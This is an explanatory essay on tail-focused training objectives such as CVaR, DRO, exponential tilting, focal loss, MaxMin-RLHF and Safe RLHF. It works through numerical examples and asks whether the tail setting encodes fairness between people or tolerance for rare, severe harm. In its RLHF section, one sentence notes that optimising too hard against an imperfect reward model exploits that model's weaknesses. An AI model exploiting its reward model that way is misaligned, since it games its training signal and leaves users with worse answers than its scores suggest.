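# Training AI on its worst cases: the value judgments in tail-focused objectives

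## How training on the worst cases works

Machine-learning models learn by adjusting their parameters, the numbers inside the model, to improve a score that is almost always an average over many examples. A tail-focused objective instead gives the worst outcomes more weight than their share of the data, and some versions ignore everything else. These worst outcomes, the highest losses or the lowest rewards, are called the tail. Researchers use such objectives to protect small groups of users from poor service and to make language models less likely to produce rare but severely harmful answers. Every such objective contains a number, the tail setting, that determines how strongly training concentrates on the tail, and someone has to choose it.

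### Loss, reward and the average

A loss measures how wrong a model was on one example. In the first phase of its training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The goal of training is to find the parameters with the lowest average loss over the dataset. The computer processes the data in batches, often of a few hundred examples, and after each batch it moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's average loss.

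With a reward, higher is better. Developers use rewards when no single output is correct, as with tone or politeness. Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its responses and scoring them with the reward model. In Lambert's account, this recipe is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction fine-tuning, which teaches format and basic instruction-following, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with verifiable answers.

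The raw material of a reward model is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which one a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give a real pair. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking. The user prefers the second answer. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

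P(the person prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the person's actual choice. If the reward model scores the preferred response two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores that response two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

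Training a reward model means minimising the average loss over all pairs. Large recent models still use exactly this objective. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, started from a language model with 72 billion parameters, added a layer that outputs a single score, and trained the resulting model on preference pairs in batches of 256. One pass through the data gave the best results.

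The final step of the recipe also optimises an average. Training adjusts the language model to maximise its expected reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model exploits the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving the language model.

### What an average can hide

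When a model is trained on its average reward, good results can offset very bad ones. Suppose a language model earns a reward of 1 on 999 prompts and −50 on the thousandth. Its average is 0.949, which is higher than that of a model that earns 0.9 on every prompt, so training on the average favors the first model despite its one severe failure. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this objection to safety methods that limit expected harm, because very safe responses offset harmful ones in the expectation and the rare severe ones remain.

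The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) starts with the example of speech recognisers that are accurate overall but have systematically high error rates on minority accents. A group that supplies 2% of the data gets 2% of the weight in the average, so how well the model serves that group has little effect on the training objective.

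Training only on the single worst case can also fail, because a few outliers can determine the result. In *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017) drew 200 artificial data points from two classes and looked for the straight line that best separates them. Minimising the average loss neglected a small cluster, because moving the line to accommodate it would have increased the loss on the large cluster by more than it reduced the loss on the small one. Minimising the largest loss also put the line in the wrong place, because a few outliers determined its position. Minimising the average of the ten largest losses produced a line closer to the best possible one. It is impossible to tell from a high loss alone whether a case has been neglected or the data point is faulty, which is partly why most tail-focused objectives allow settings between the average and the single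 worst case.

For example, two models might serve the same ten users. Model A gives nine users a loss of 1 and one user a loss of 10. Model B gives all ten a loss of 3. The average loss is 1.9 for A and 3 for B, so A does better under ordinary training, which minimizes the average.

### The quantile and CVaR

The simplest way to describe a tail is by the point where it begins, called the quantile. If α is the share of worst outcomes that counts as the tail, the quantile is the smallest loss that at least a share 1 − α of cases do not exceed. People in finance call it value at risk. With α = 0.2, the quantile for model A is 1, since nine users in ten have a loss of 1. It would still be 1 if the tenth user had a loss of 1,000, because the quantile does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are.

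Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills that gap by averaging the losses within the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the largest loss. For model A at α = 0.2, the worst fifth of ten users is two people, one with a loss of 10 and one with a loss of 1, so CVaR is 5.5. If the tail includes only part of a user, that user's loss counts in proportion. At α = 0.25 the tail holds two and a half users, so CVaR is (10 + 1 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 4.6. Much of the finance literature quotes 1 − α instead, so a "95% level" there means α = 0.05.

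Direct use of this definition in training is awkward. The members of the tail depend on the model, and the model changes at every step. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, solved this for investment portfolios with a formula that does not need the quantile in advance:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × the average of max(loss − η, 0) ]

The extra variable, η, is a trial threshold. The formula averages the part of each example's loss above η, counting losses below η as zero, then multiplies that average by 1/α and adds η. For model A at α = 0.2, η = 0 gives 9.5, η = 1 gives 5.5, η = 5 gives 7.5, and η = 10 gives 10. The minimum, 5.5, is the CVaR, and it occurs at the quantile, η = 1.

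It is not hard to see why the best threshold lands there. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the total. It also reduces the excess of every example above the threshold, which saves 1/α times the share of examples up there. If that share is larger than α, raising the threshold pays; if it is smaller, lowering it pays. The two effects balance where a share α of the losses lies above η. (Where many examples have the same loss, as in the ten-user case, the threshold stops at the step where the share passes α.)

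*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) also gives η an economic reading, as cash paid in advance against an uncertain loss. Each unit of loss that the advance payment doesn't cover costs 1/α afterwards. That is five at α = 0.2 and a hundred at α = 0.01, so a smaller tail fraction makes it worth paying more in advance.

Training can therefore search for the model's parameters and the threshold at the same time. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that this joint search gives the same answer as minimising CVaR, and that the problem stays convex (it has no false minima) whenever the individual losses are convex. Neural network losses are not convex, so that guarantee does not carry over to language models, but the formula still applies. In Fan and colleagues' version of the procedure, the computer draws an example and updates the model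 only if the example's loss exceeds the current threshold. It then moves the threshold up or down so that, over time, the intended share of examples has losses above it.

For rewards, the formula becomes the maximum over η of η minus 1/α times the average shortfall below η. Liu, Wu and colleagues use this form for language models, with a small network that learns the threshold η for each prompt.

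### CVaR as a worst-case reweighting

CVaR has a second exact description, and it looks quite unlike the first. In a dataset of N examples each one normally has weight 1/N. Imagine an opponent who may redistribute the weights to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, under one rule: no example may get more than 1/α times its normal weight. The highest value that the opponent can reach is CVaR. In the notation of Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, with qᵢ for the new weight of example i:

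CVaR(α) = the maximum of Σ qᵢ × lossᵢ, where every qᵢ lies between 0 and 1/(αN) and the weights sum to 1

The opponent's best plan is to put as much weight as the cap allows on the example with the largest loss, then on the next largest, and so on. Since each example can hold at most 1/(αN), the weight runs out after αN examples, which are the worst fraction α. For model A at α = 0.2, each user's normal weight is 0.1 and the cap is 0.5. The opponent puts 0.5 on the loss of 10 and 0.5 on a loss of 1, which gives 5.5 again. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (Agrawal, Doko and colleagues, 2026) gives the same pair of formulas for rewards, with an opponent who pushes the weighted average down.

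Because the two formulas are equivalent, α has two interpretations. In the threshold formula, α = 0.1 means that only the worst tenth of cases count. In the reweighting formula, it means that the model should do well even if its future users or prompts differ from the training data, as long as no kind of case becomes more than ten times as common as it was in training.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst reweighting of the data within a chosen distance of the original weights. Capping each weight gives CVaR. Other versions limit the total change in the weights, often measured by the χ² divergence, which here is the average of (N × qᵢ − 1)² over all N examples, where qᵢ is the weight on example i. The divergence is 0 when no weight changes and grows as weight concentrates on fewer examples. The largest divergence the developer allows is called the radius.

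Hashimoto and colleagues connect the radius to the size of a group. If a group makes up a share s of the data, a radius of (1/s − 1)² guarantees that the worst-case loss is at least as high as that group's average loss. A developer who lowers the worst-case loss therefore also limits the group's average loss, without knowing who belongs to the group. For a group that makes up a tenth of users, the formula gives a radius of 81. This is larger than needed, since in the ten-user example a radius of 9 already lets the opponent put all the weight on one person. Levy and colleagues define the same divergence with a factor of one half, which turns the radius of 81 into 40.5, so a radius quoted without its definition is ambiguous by a factor of two.

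### Top-k loss and the size of the batch

Fan and colleagues' average top-k loss is the average of the k largest losses among n examples. It equals the ordinary average when k = n and the maximum when k = 1. It is CVaR with α = k/n, and their reformulation is the threshold formula with k/n in place of α.

The natural way to apply it in large-scale training is to compute the losses in each batch, keep the k largest, and discard the rest. Levy and colleagues point out that this is essentially the same as estimating CVaR from each batch. But the tail fraction α then depends on the batch size as well as on k. Keeping the ten largest losses means α = 0.1 in a batch of 100 and α = 0.01 in a batch of 1,000. In batches of 256, the size *Nemotron-Cascade* used for its reward model, α would be about 0.04. An engineer who makes the batches ten times larger to use the hardware better, without changing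 k, also makes the tail fraction ten times smaller.

Working in batches also tends to underestimate the CVaR. Take a large population in which one user in ten has a loss of 10 and the others have a loss of 1. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. In random batches of ten, keeping only the largest loss, about 35% of batches contain none of the badly served users, and the kept loss averages 6.9. In batches of 100, keeping the ten largest losses, the average is 8.9. Levy and colleagues prove that batch estimates of CVaR are always too low on average, and their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of k, the batch size times α. In their experiments on recognising digits and photographs, the error was negligible even in batches of ten, so it is usually smaller than the theoretical worst case.

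A small α also means that training needs more gradient evaluations, each of which calculates how a change in the parameters would alter one example's loss. For convex losses, the number their methods need grows in proportion to 1/α, and they show that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. This is to be expected when only a fraction α of the examples provides information about the tail.

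### Focal weighting and exponential tilting

Some methods give each example a weight that rises smoothly with its difficulty, without setting a cutoff between the tail and the rest. Hard-example reweighting gives more training weight to examples that the model currently gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

The best-known formula, focal loss, comes from computer vision. Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) to improve object detectors that examine around 100,000 locations in an image, nearly all of them background. The detector gets most of these right with a small loss each, but together the small losses outweigh the losses from the few locations that contain an object. Focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and γ, the focusing exponent, is 0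 or more. At γ = 0 the loss is unchanged. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best in their experiments.

With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and an example at p = 0.5 keeps 25%, so the uncertain example gets 25 times the weight of the confident one. Its loss was already 6.6 times as large, so it contributes about 160 times as much to the total. The same factor can be used to train a reward model, where p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person actually made. Unlike CVaR, focal weighting never multiplies a loss by more than 1. It shrinks the losses of easy examples and leaves those of the hardest almost unchanged. It also weights each example without comparing it with any other, so no fixed share of the data counts as the tail.

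Exponential tilting does compare. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, replace the average loss with

tilted loss = (1/t) × log( the average of e^(t × loss) )

Training then weights each example in proportion to e^(t × loss). As t approaches 0, the objective approaches the ordinary average loss, and as t grows without limit, it approaches the largest loss. Negative values of t suppress high losses, which helps when they come from corrupted data. For model A, the badly served user gets 40% of the total weight at t = 0.2, four times the normal share, and 99.9% at t = 1.

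Tilting can also be written exactly as DRO. Li and colleagues show that, for positive t, it equals the worst case against an opponent who may choose any weights but incurs a penalty for moving away from equal ones. The penalty is 1/t times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the distance between distributions. CVaR puts a hard cap on the weights and gives most examples none, whereas tilting gives every example some weight. Blier-Wong and colleagues place both in one family, derived from the formula with the advance payment. The charge on the uncovered loss rises linearly for CVaR and exponentially for tilting.

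The effect of a given t depends on the scale of the losses. If a developer doubles every loss, t = 0.2 behaves as t = 0.4 did before. A tail fraction is a share of cases, so it does not depend on the scale.

### Two models and one setting

The CVaR of model A is 1 + 0.9/α when α is at least 0.1, and 10 when α is smaller. Model B has a CVaR of 3 at every α, because all its users have the same loss. The two models are equal at α = 0.45. For the same models and users, a developer who sets α = 0.2 would therefore choose model B, because its CVaR is 3 and model A's is 5.5, while one who sets α = 0.5 would choose model A, whose CVaR falls to 2.8.

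The other objectives have a switching point as well:

| Objective | Setting | Value that gives the plain average | Values that favour model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | tail fraction α | 1 | below 0.45 |
| Top-k loss over the ten users | k | 10 | 4 or fewer |
| DRO with χ² divergence (no factor of one half) | radius | 0 | above about 0.17 |
| Exponential tilting | t | 0 | above about 0.19 |
| Focal weighting | exponent γ | 0 | above about 21.5 |

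The last row, which assumes that each loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, shows that tail-focused objectives can disagree. At γ = 2, the value that Lin and colleagues recommend, model A still scores better under focal weighting, with a loss of 1.36 against 2.71 for model B. A loss of 3 already corresponds to a low probability, so focal weighting barely reduces the losses of model B's users but greatly reduces those of model A's nine well-served users. Lowering α or k puts more emphasis on the tail, as does raising the radius, t or γ.

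Training searches among a vast number of possible models, and the objective determines how they rank. Most comparisons will be less stark than this one, and when one model is better for every user, all these objectives give it the higher rank. When a model has lower losses for some users but higher losses for others, the data alone do not determine its rank, so the result depends on the tail setting.

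This raises three questions. The first is what a developer expresses by picking a value. The choice may reflect a judgment about fairness between people, a tolerance for rare and severe harm, or an assumption that an adversary will look for the worst case. It may also be a technical choice about what trains well, with no more moral content than the choice of batch size. The second question is who makes the choice in practice. The third is whether the developer should record the value and the reasons for it, as an organisation does with a policy.

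## The view that the setting is a judgment about fairness between people

When the losses in a dataset belong to different people, the training objective determines who gets good service and who gets bad. On one view, the tail setting is therefore a moral weight: how much worse a developer will make things for well-served people to help badly served ones. Hashimoto and colleagues argue for this view most directly. They treat accuracy as a resource to distribute among users, and they draw on the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

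### How average training can drive a group away

Their case rests partly on what happens after a model is released. People whom a speech recogniser keeps misunderstanding tend to stop using it, so the next version is trained on less of their speech. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model of this process, the share of a group's users who stay for the next round falls as the group's average loss rises, and a fixed number of new users joins each round.

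Suppose two groups start with 1,000 users each and gain 1,000 newcomers a round. The model gets 10% of queries wrong for one group and 50% for the other, and each round, each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate. The groups stop growing when departures match arrivals, at 10,000 and 2,000 users. The badly served group has gone from half of the users to a sixth, so it will have a sixth of the weight when the developer retrains the model to minimize average error. The average error rate has fallen from 30% to 17%, even though the model has not improved for anyone.

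Groups that start out equal in size and equally well served can also become unequal. In one of the paper's examples, a model must choose a single number for two groups, one that wants −1 and one that wants 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the model's choice and the number they want. When the groups are equal, average training chooses 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. But if a share e^(−loss) of users stays each round and one group happens to become slightly larger, the model's choice moves towards that group's number, more of its users stay, and its lead grows by about 10% in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two clusters of points that a single line could classify well. Average training found that line at first, but in most runs the minority group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. DRO kept the minority group's accuracy at about 80%.

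They then tested an autocomplete system on people. The training data were 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. The researchers set the share of African-American English at five levels from 10% to 90% and trained two simple language models at each level, one on the average loss and one with DRO. For each of the ten systems, 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk retyped tweets in one dialect and 50 in the other. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers fed the answers into their model of how users come and go. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, and lowered both only slightly for the majority.

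This is good evidence that the objective can matter to users, though it is less direct than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned dialects to workers, who did not necessarily speak them, and simulated the changes over time. The workers' comments also suggest that they cared more about having slang completed than common words, so the loss did not quite measure what they wanted.

### The smallest group with a claim

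In Hashimoto and colleagues' method, the moral choice is the value of s, the population share of the smallest group the developer wants to protect. The radius formula, (1/s − 1)², gives 16 for a share of 20%, 81 for 10% and 361 for 5%. The developer can't calculate s from the data, because the method is meant for cases where nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, so someone has to decide how small a group can be and still have a claim to protection.

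The published formula gives a larger radius than necessary, so it also protects groups smaller than s and puts more emphasis on the tail than the chosen s implies. The opponent in DRO puts all the weight on a group by multiplying each member's weight by 1/s and everyone else's by 0. The χ² divergence of that change is s(1/s − 1)² + (1 − s), which simplifies to 1/s − 1. A radius of 16 therefore covers every group above about 6% of the data, and a radius of 81 covers every group above about 1.2%.

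The link is simpler with CVaR, because the tail fraction α is itself the smallest protected share. If a group's share s is at least α, the opponent can put all the weight evenly on that group, because this multiplies each member's weight by 1/s, which is within the cap of 1/α. The weighted average is then the group's average loss. CVaR is the highest weighted average the opponent can reach, so the group's average loss cannot be above it.

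The guarantee holds at once for every group that is large enough, whether the group is defined by age, dialect, disability or some combination of these. This helps because regulations such as the EU's GDPR restrict the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. Even with full records, checking each group separately takes a test set that grows with the number of groups, which soon becomes impractical when groups combine sex, age and race. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proposes taking the CVaR across groups as a looser standard that needs less test data.

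But the guarantee only sets a ceiling on a group's average loss. Two groups can have very different averages below it, and it doesn't cover a group that makes up less than α of the population. In the ten-user example, model A's CVaR at α = 0.2 is 5.5, so no two users can have an average loss above 5.5, yet one user has a loss of 10. The ceiling can also be far above every group's average if losses vary widely within groups. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people in the tail may not belong to the groups that have suffered from discrimination.

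### Matching settings to moral positions

If a person's loss measures the harm to that person, every objective ranks distributions of harm, as a theory of distributive justice does. Most tail settings then have a recognisable counterpart in moral philosophy, though no match is exact.

| Setting | Nearest moral position | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | Average utilitarianism | The average can improve because badly served people leave |
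| α near 0 | Maximin | Rawls applied his principle to a society's institutions, after equal liberties and fair opportunity |
| α in between | Maximin for a worst-off group of fixed size | Benefits just outside the tail count for nothing |
| Mix of mean and CVaR | Rank-weighted welfare | Two people's claims can depend on how a third person fares |
| Tilting, t | Prioritarianism | The strength of the priority depends on the scale of the loss |
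| Focal exponent, γ | Prioritarianism, up to a point | The weight on further improvement falls again for the very worst off |
| Fixed loss threshold | Sufficiency | The threshold rarely corresponds to "enough" of anything |

In an example from Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Heidari and colleagues think the unequal model is better, since one person loses 0.02 while the other four gain a total of 1.02. Maximin ranks the equal model higher, as does CVaR at any α below 0.24. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, describe a common fix for maximin, which compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off, and so on. It would not change the ranking here, because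 the two models already differ in the worst-off person's benefit.

A tail fraction between the extremes is less demanding but harder to justify. CVaR gives equal weight to everyone in the tail, as a utilitarian would, and no weight to anyone outside it. It is hard to think of a moral reason for such a sharp cutoff at a particular rank.

Mixing CVaR with the mean removes the indifference. With equal parts of each and α = 0.2, people outside the tail have half their normal weight and people inside it have three times their normal weight. This is a form of rank-weighted welfare, in which everyone counts but a person's weight depends on their rank from best to worst off. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) derives such rules from a game in which one player designs a society and an opponent then chooses whose life the designer will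 lead. The designer's best strategy is maximin if the opponent can choose anyone, utilitarianism if the opponent must pick a person at random, and rank-weighted welfare if the opponent must use a fixed list of probabilities but can decide who gets which.

When weights depend on rank, the choice between two models can, oddly, depend on the loss of someone whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the choice affects only two of ten users. The even model gives each of them a loss of 4, and the uneven model gives one a loss of 6 and the other a loss of 1. If the remaining eight users have no loss, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 4 for the even model and 3.5 for the uneven one, so the uneven model wins. If one of those eight has a loss of 10 under both models, the figures become 7 and 8, and the even model wins. Mixing the mean into the objective does not prevent this reversal.

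Prioritarianism avoids this because the moral weight of a benefit depends on how badly off its recipient is, not on how well off others are. Exponential tilting has the same structure because it ranks models by the average of e^(t × loss), where each person's contribution depends only on their own loss.

Focal weighting also resembles prioritarianism, except at high losses. At γ = 2, a small reduction in a person's loss counts 0.39 times as much as under ordinary training if the loss is 0.5, 1.22 times as much if it is 2.3, and 1.05 times as much if it is 5. The most weight goes to people for whom the model gives the right answer a probability of about a tenth, rather than to those it serves worst.

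A developer can accidentally switch from a relative standard to the absolute one in the last row of the table by not updating the loss threshold. In sufficiency views, what matters is that everyone has enough. CVaR sets no fixed level that counts as enough, because its threshold moves with the losses and there is always a worst fraction. For their simulation, however, Hashimoto and colleagues set the threshold to 0.95, the best value for s = 20%, and kept it there. The objective then counted only losses above 0.95, so if every loss had fallen below that level, training would have had nothing left to improve.

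### Comparing one person's loss with another's

All these matches assume that a loss of 3 is the same harm whoever suffers it. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, states explicitly that one measure of harm must apply to everyone and that how to construct it depends on the application.

Tail-focused objectives rely on this assumption more heavily than the average does. Suppose one language is inherently harder to predict, which adds 2 to its speakers' loss under any model. Under average training, this doesn't affect which model is best, because every model's score rises by the same amount. Under CVaR, it may move those speakers into the tail and keep them there, even if the model serves them as well as any model could. The average requires only that reducing the loss by 1 is worth the same to everybody, while CVaR also requires that loss levels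 are comparable between people, because its weights depend on who is worse off. Whether real tails contain the worst-off people is an empirical question.

### Aversion to inequality and aversion to risk

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be in it. This turns a question about fairness into one about risk, and the answer depends on what the choosers know and how cautious they are.

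In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave the choosers an equal chance of being anyone. A rational chooser would then maximise expected utility by choosing the society with the highest average utility, which corresponds to α = 1 in training. Rawls gave the choosers no probabilities and argued that they would choose the society whose worst position was best. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by this rule, known as maximin, because anyone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in another city for fear of a plane crash on the way.

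The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between the two. She argues that a rational person may weight the worse outcomes of a gamble more heavily than their probabilities, and that anyone choosing for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should be cautious. Applied behind the veil, her argument leads to rank-weighted welfare. CVaR is an extreme case of her formula that gives no weight to outcomes outside the worst fraction α.

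Rigobon shows that, behind the veil, the tilt t is also exactly the degree of risk aversion of someone who might turn out to be any of the users. The tilted objective is then equivalent to a utilitarian one in which harm grows exponentially with loss. Someone who follows Harsanyi could therefore accept a high t without giving priority to anyone, because they think a loss of 4 really is far more than twice as bad for a person as a loss of 2. A prioritarian could accept the same t and hold that the harm is only twice as great but that people who are that badly off have a stronger claim. The two would train identical models, so no one could tell from the value of t which of them chose it.

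Risk and inequality still differ in practice, and whether a tail objective reflects the difference depends on what the developer averages before looking at the tail. Suppose two systems each have a loss of 10 on a tenth of prompts and 1 on the rest. In the first, every user gets the bad result on one prompt in ten. In the second, a tenth of the users get it every time. Both systems are risky, but only the second is unfair, and a CVaR over prompts at α = 0.1 is 10 for both. If the developer instead averages each user's losses and then takes the CVaR over users, the result is 1.9 for the first system and 10 for the second. A small α over single prompts is therefore weak evidence that a developer cares about inequality.

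The choice between individuals and groups also matters. Rigobon trained models to predict reoffending from arrest records in Broward County, Florida. As the tilt on individual losses increased, the largest individual loss fell. The average losses of the racial groups became more equal, but the mean and maximum of those group losses both rose.

### Penalising gaps between groups

Developers who know the groups can apply the tail setting directly to group averages. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) calls a model perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss. It approaches this by minimising the overall average loss plus λ times a measure of how far the group averages deviate from one another, such as the standard deviation. For two groups of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap between their average losses.

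In that case λ = 0 gives the ordinary average and λ = 1 gives the loss of the worse-off group, which is maximin. When λ is above 1, the score can improve even though one group becomes worse off and nobody becomes better off. For example, if the groups have losses of 0 and 2 and λ is 2, the score is 1 + 2 = 3. If the better-off group's loss rises to 2, the score improves to 2. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

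Williamson and Menon's axioms exclude such measures. Dentcheva and Tian (2026) explain in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* that every measure that satisfies the axioms is a coherent risk measure, a type of measure that comes from finance. A coherent measure never falls when losses rise. If all losses rise by the same amount, it rises by that amount, and if all losses double, it doubles. It is also convex, so its value for a blend of two sets of losses is never higher than the same blend of its values for each set.

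CVaR is coherent, and with two groups of equal size it is equivalent to a gap penalty with λ = 1/α − 1, for α between 0.5 and 1. The choice of tail fraction α therefore determines how much the developer will let the better-off group's loss rise to reduce the worse-off group's loss. At α = 0.8, λ is 0.25, and the developer will accept an increase of up to 1.67 in the better-off group's loss to reduce the worse-off group's loss by 1.

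It also shows that minimising inequality and helping the worst off are different aims, which researchers sometimes confuse. Wang and colleagues define Rawlsian fairness as the lowest possible variance in average utility between groups. A model that serves every group equally badly meets that definition, and it is hard to see how Rawls could have accepted it.

### A reward model for each group

People also differ in what they want from a model. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer another. A reward model trained on all their preferences learns a probability of 0.8 that the first is preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. A language model trained to maximise that reward will favour the majority's response.

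*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem. It defines a group's alignment gap as the reward the group would get from a model trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the shared model. The paper proves a lower bound on this gap that is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how far its preferences differ from those of the others. With two groups of 80% and 20%, the bound is four times as high for the minority.

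Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. Their proof assumes that rewards are linear in the features of a response, but the broader point hardly needs a proof, since no single language model can be ideal for two groups that want different things. Their own method, MaxMin-RLHF, has the same limit because it also produces one language model for everyone. When preferences conflict, it can only change how the shortfall is divided between the groups.

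The method starts with several reward models. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Then it trains the language model for

the maximum over language models of [ the lowest expected reward of any group − β × the distance from the starting model ]

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise it.

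Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. Since a review can easily be both, this experiment provides little evidence about what happens when one group's gain is another's loss.

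The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences, which GPT-4 simulated. With ten times as many users in group A as in group B, a single reward model predicted A's choices correctly 72% of the time and B's only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 also judged the final models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each one won against the original Tulu2-7B, by group A's preferences and then by group B's:

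| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The majority seems to lose almost nothing. Across the three pairs and majorities of two, six and ten to one, group A, the majority, did better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward model in six of nine comparisons, and lost at most about one point in the other three. Group B gained between 4 and 16 points.

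These figures probably overstate the method's benefits. They come from 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and the experiment could not have detected a modest loss for the majority. MaxMin-RLHF also appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups. In that comparison, group B's gains are 8, 2 and 3 points. Part of the larger gains may come from balanced data rather than the maximin objective.

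The method also has to compare rewards between groups, although Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. If group B's scores all happened to be 5 points higher, the algorithm might never treat group B as worse off. Someone has to decide what counts as an equally good outcome for each group before "the lowest reward of any group" has moral meaning.

Someone also has to choose the number of groups, which was two in the Tulu2-7B experiments. With one group, the method reduces to ordinary training on pooled preferences, and with one group per person, it protects the single worst-off individual. MaxMin-RLHF has no explicit tail fraction, but the number of groups plays much the same role, because a minority too small to form a group is averaged into a larger one.

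## The view that the setting is a tolerance for rare, severe harm

Some harms matter because of how severe they are, whoever suffers them. A language model that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a drug has failed badly, even if it serves every group of users equally well. On the safety-engineering view, the tail setting expresses how much rare, severe harm a developer will accept. An engineer makes a similar choice when designing a dam to withstand every flood except those with less than a 1% chance in any year, and a bank makes one when deciding how large a trading loss to prepare for. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) suggest that a medical system may need almost no tolerance for harmful outputs, while a general assistant can accept a looser trade-off.

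Rare failures also add up. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a deployed model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk. At that rate, a billion answers would contain about 1,000 failures.

### Why a limit on average harm is not enough

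Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, already treats safety separately from helpfulness. It trains two scoring models on human preferences: a reward model for helpfulness, and a cost model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The language model then has to solve this problem:

maximise [ average reward − β × distance from the starting model ], subject to average cost ≤ τ

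The developer chooses the limit τ. During training, a multiplier converts cost into lost reward. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the average cost is below it.

As with average reward, safe responses can offset harmful ones. If τ is 0 and the cost model gives 990 responses a cost of −1 and ten responses a cost of 90, the average cost is −0.09, so the model meets the limit. The multiplier then falls towards zero, and training puts less and less weight on removing the ten severely harmful responses.

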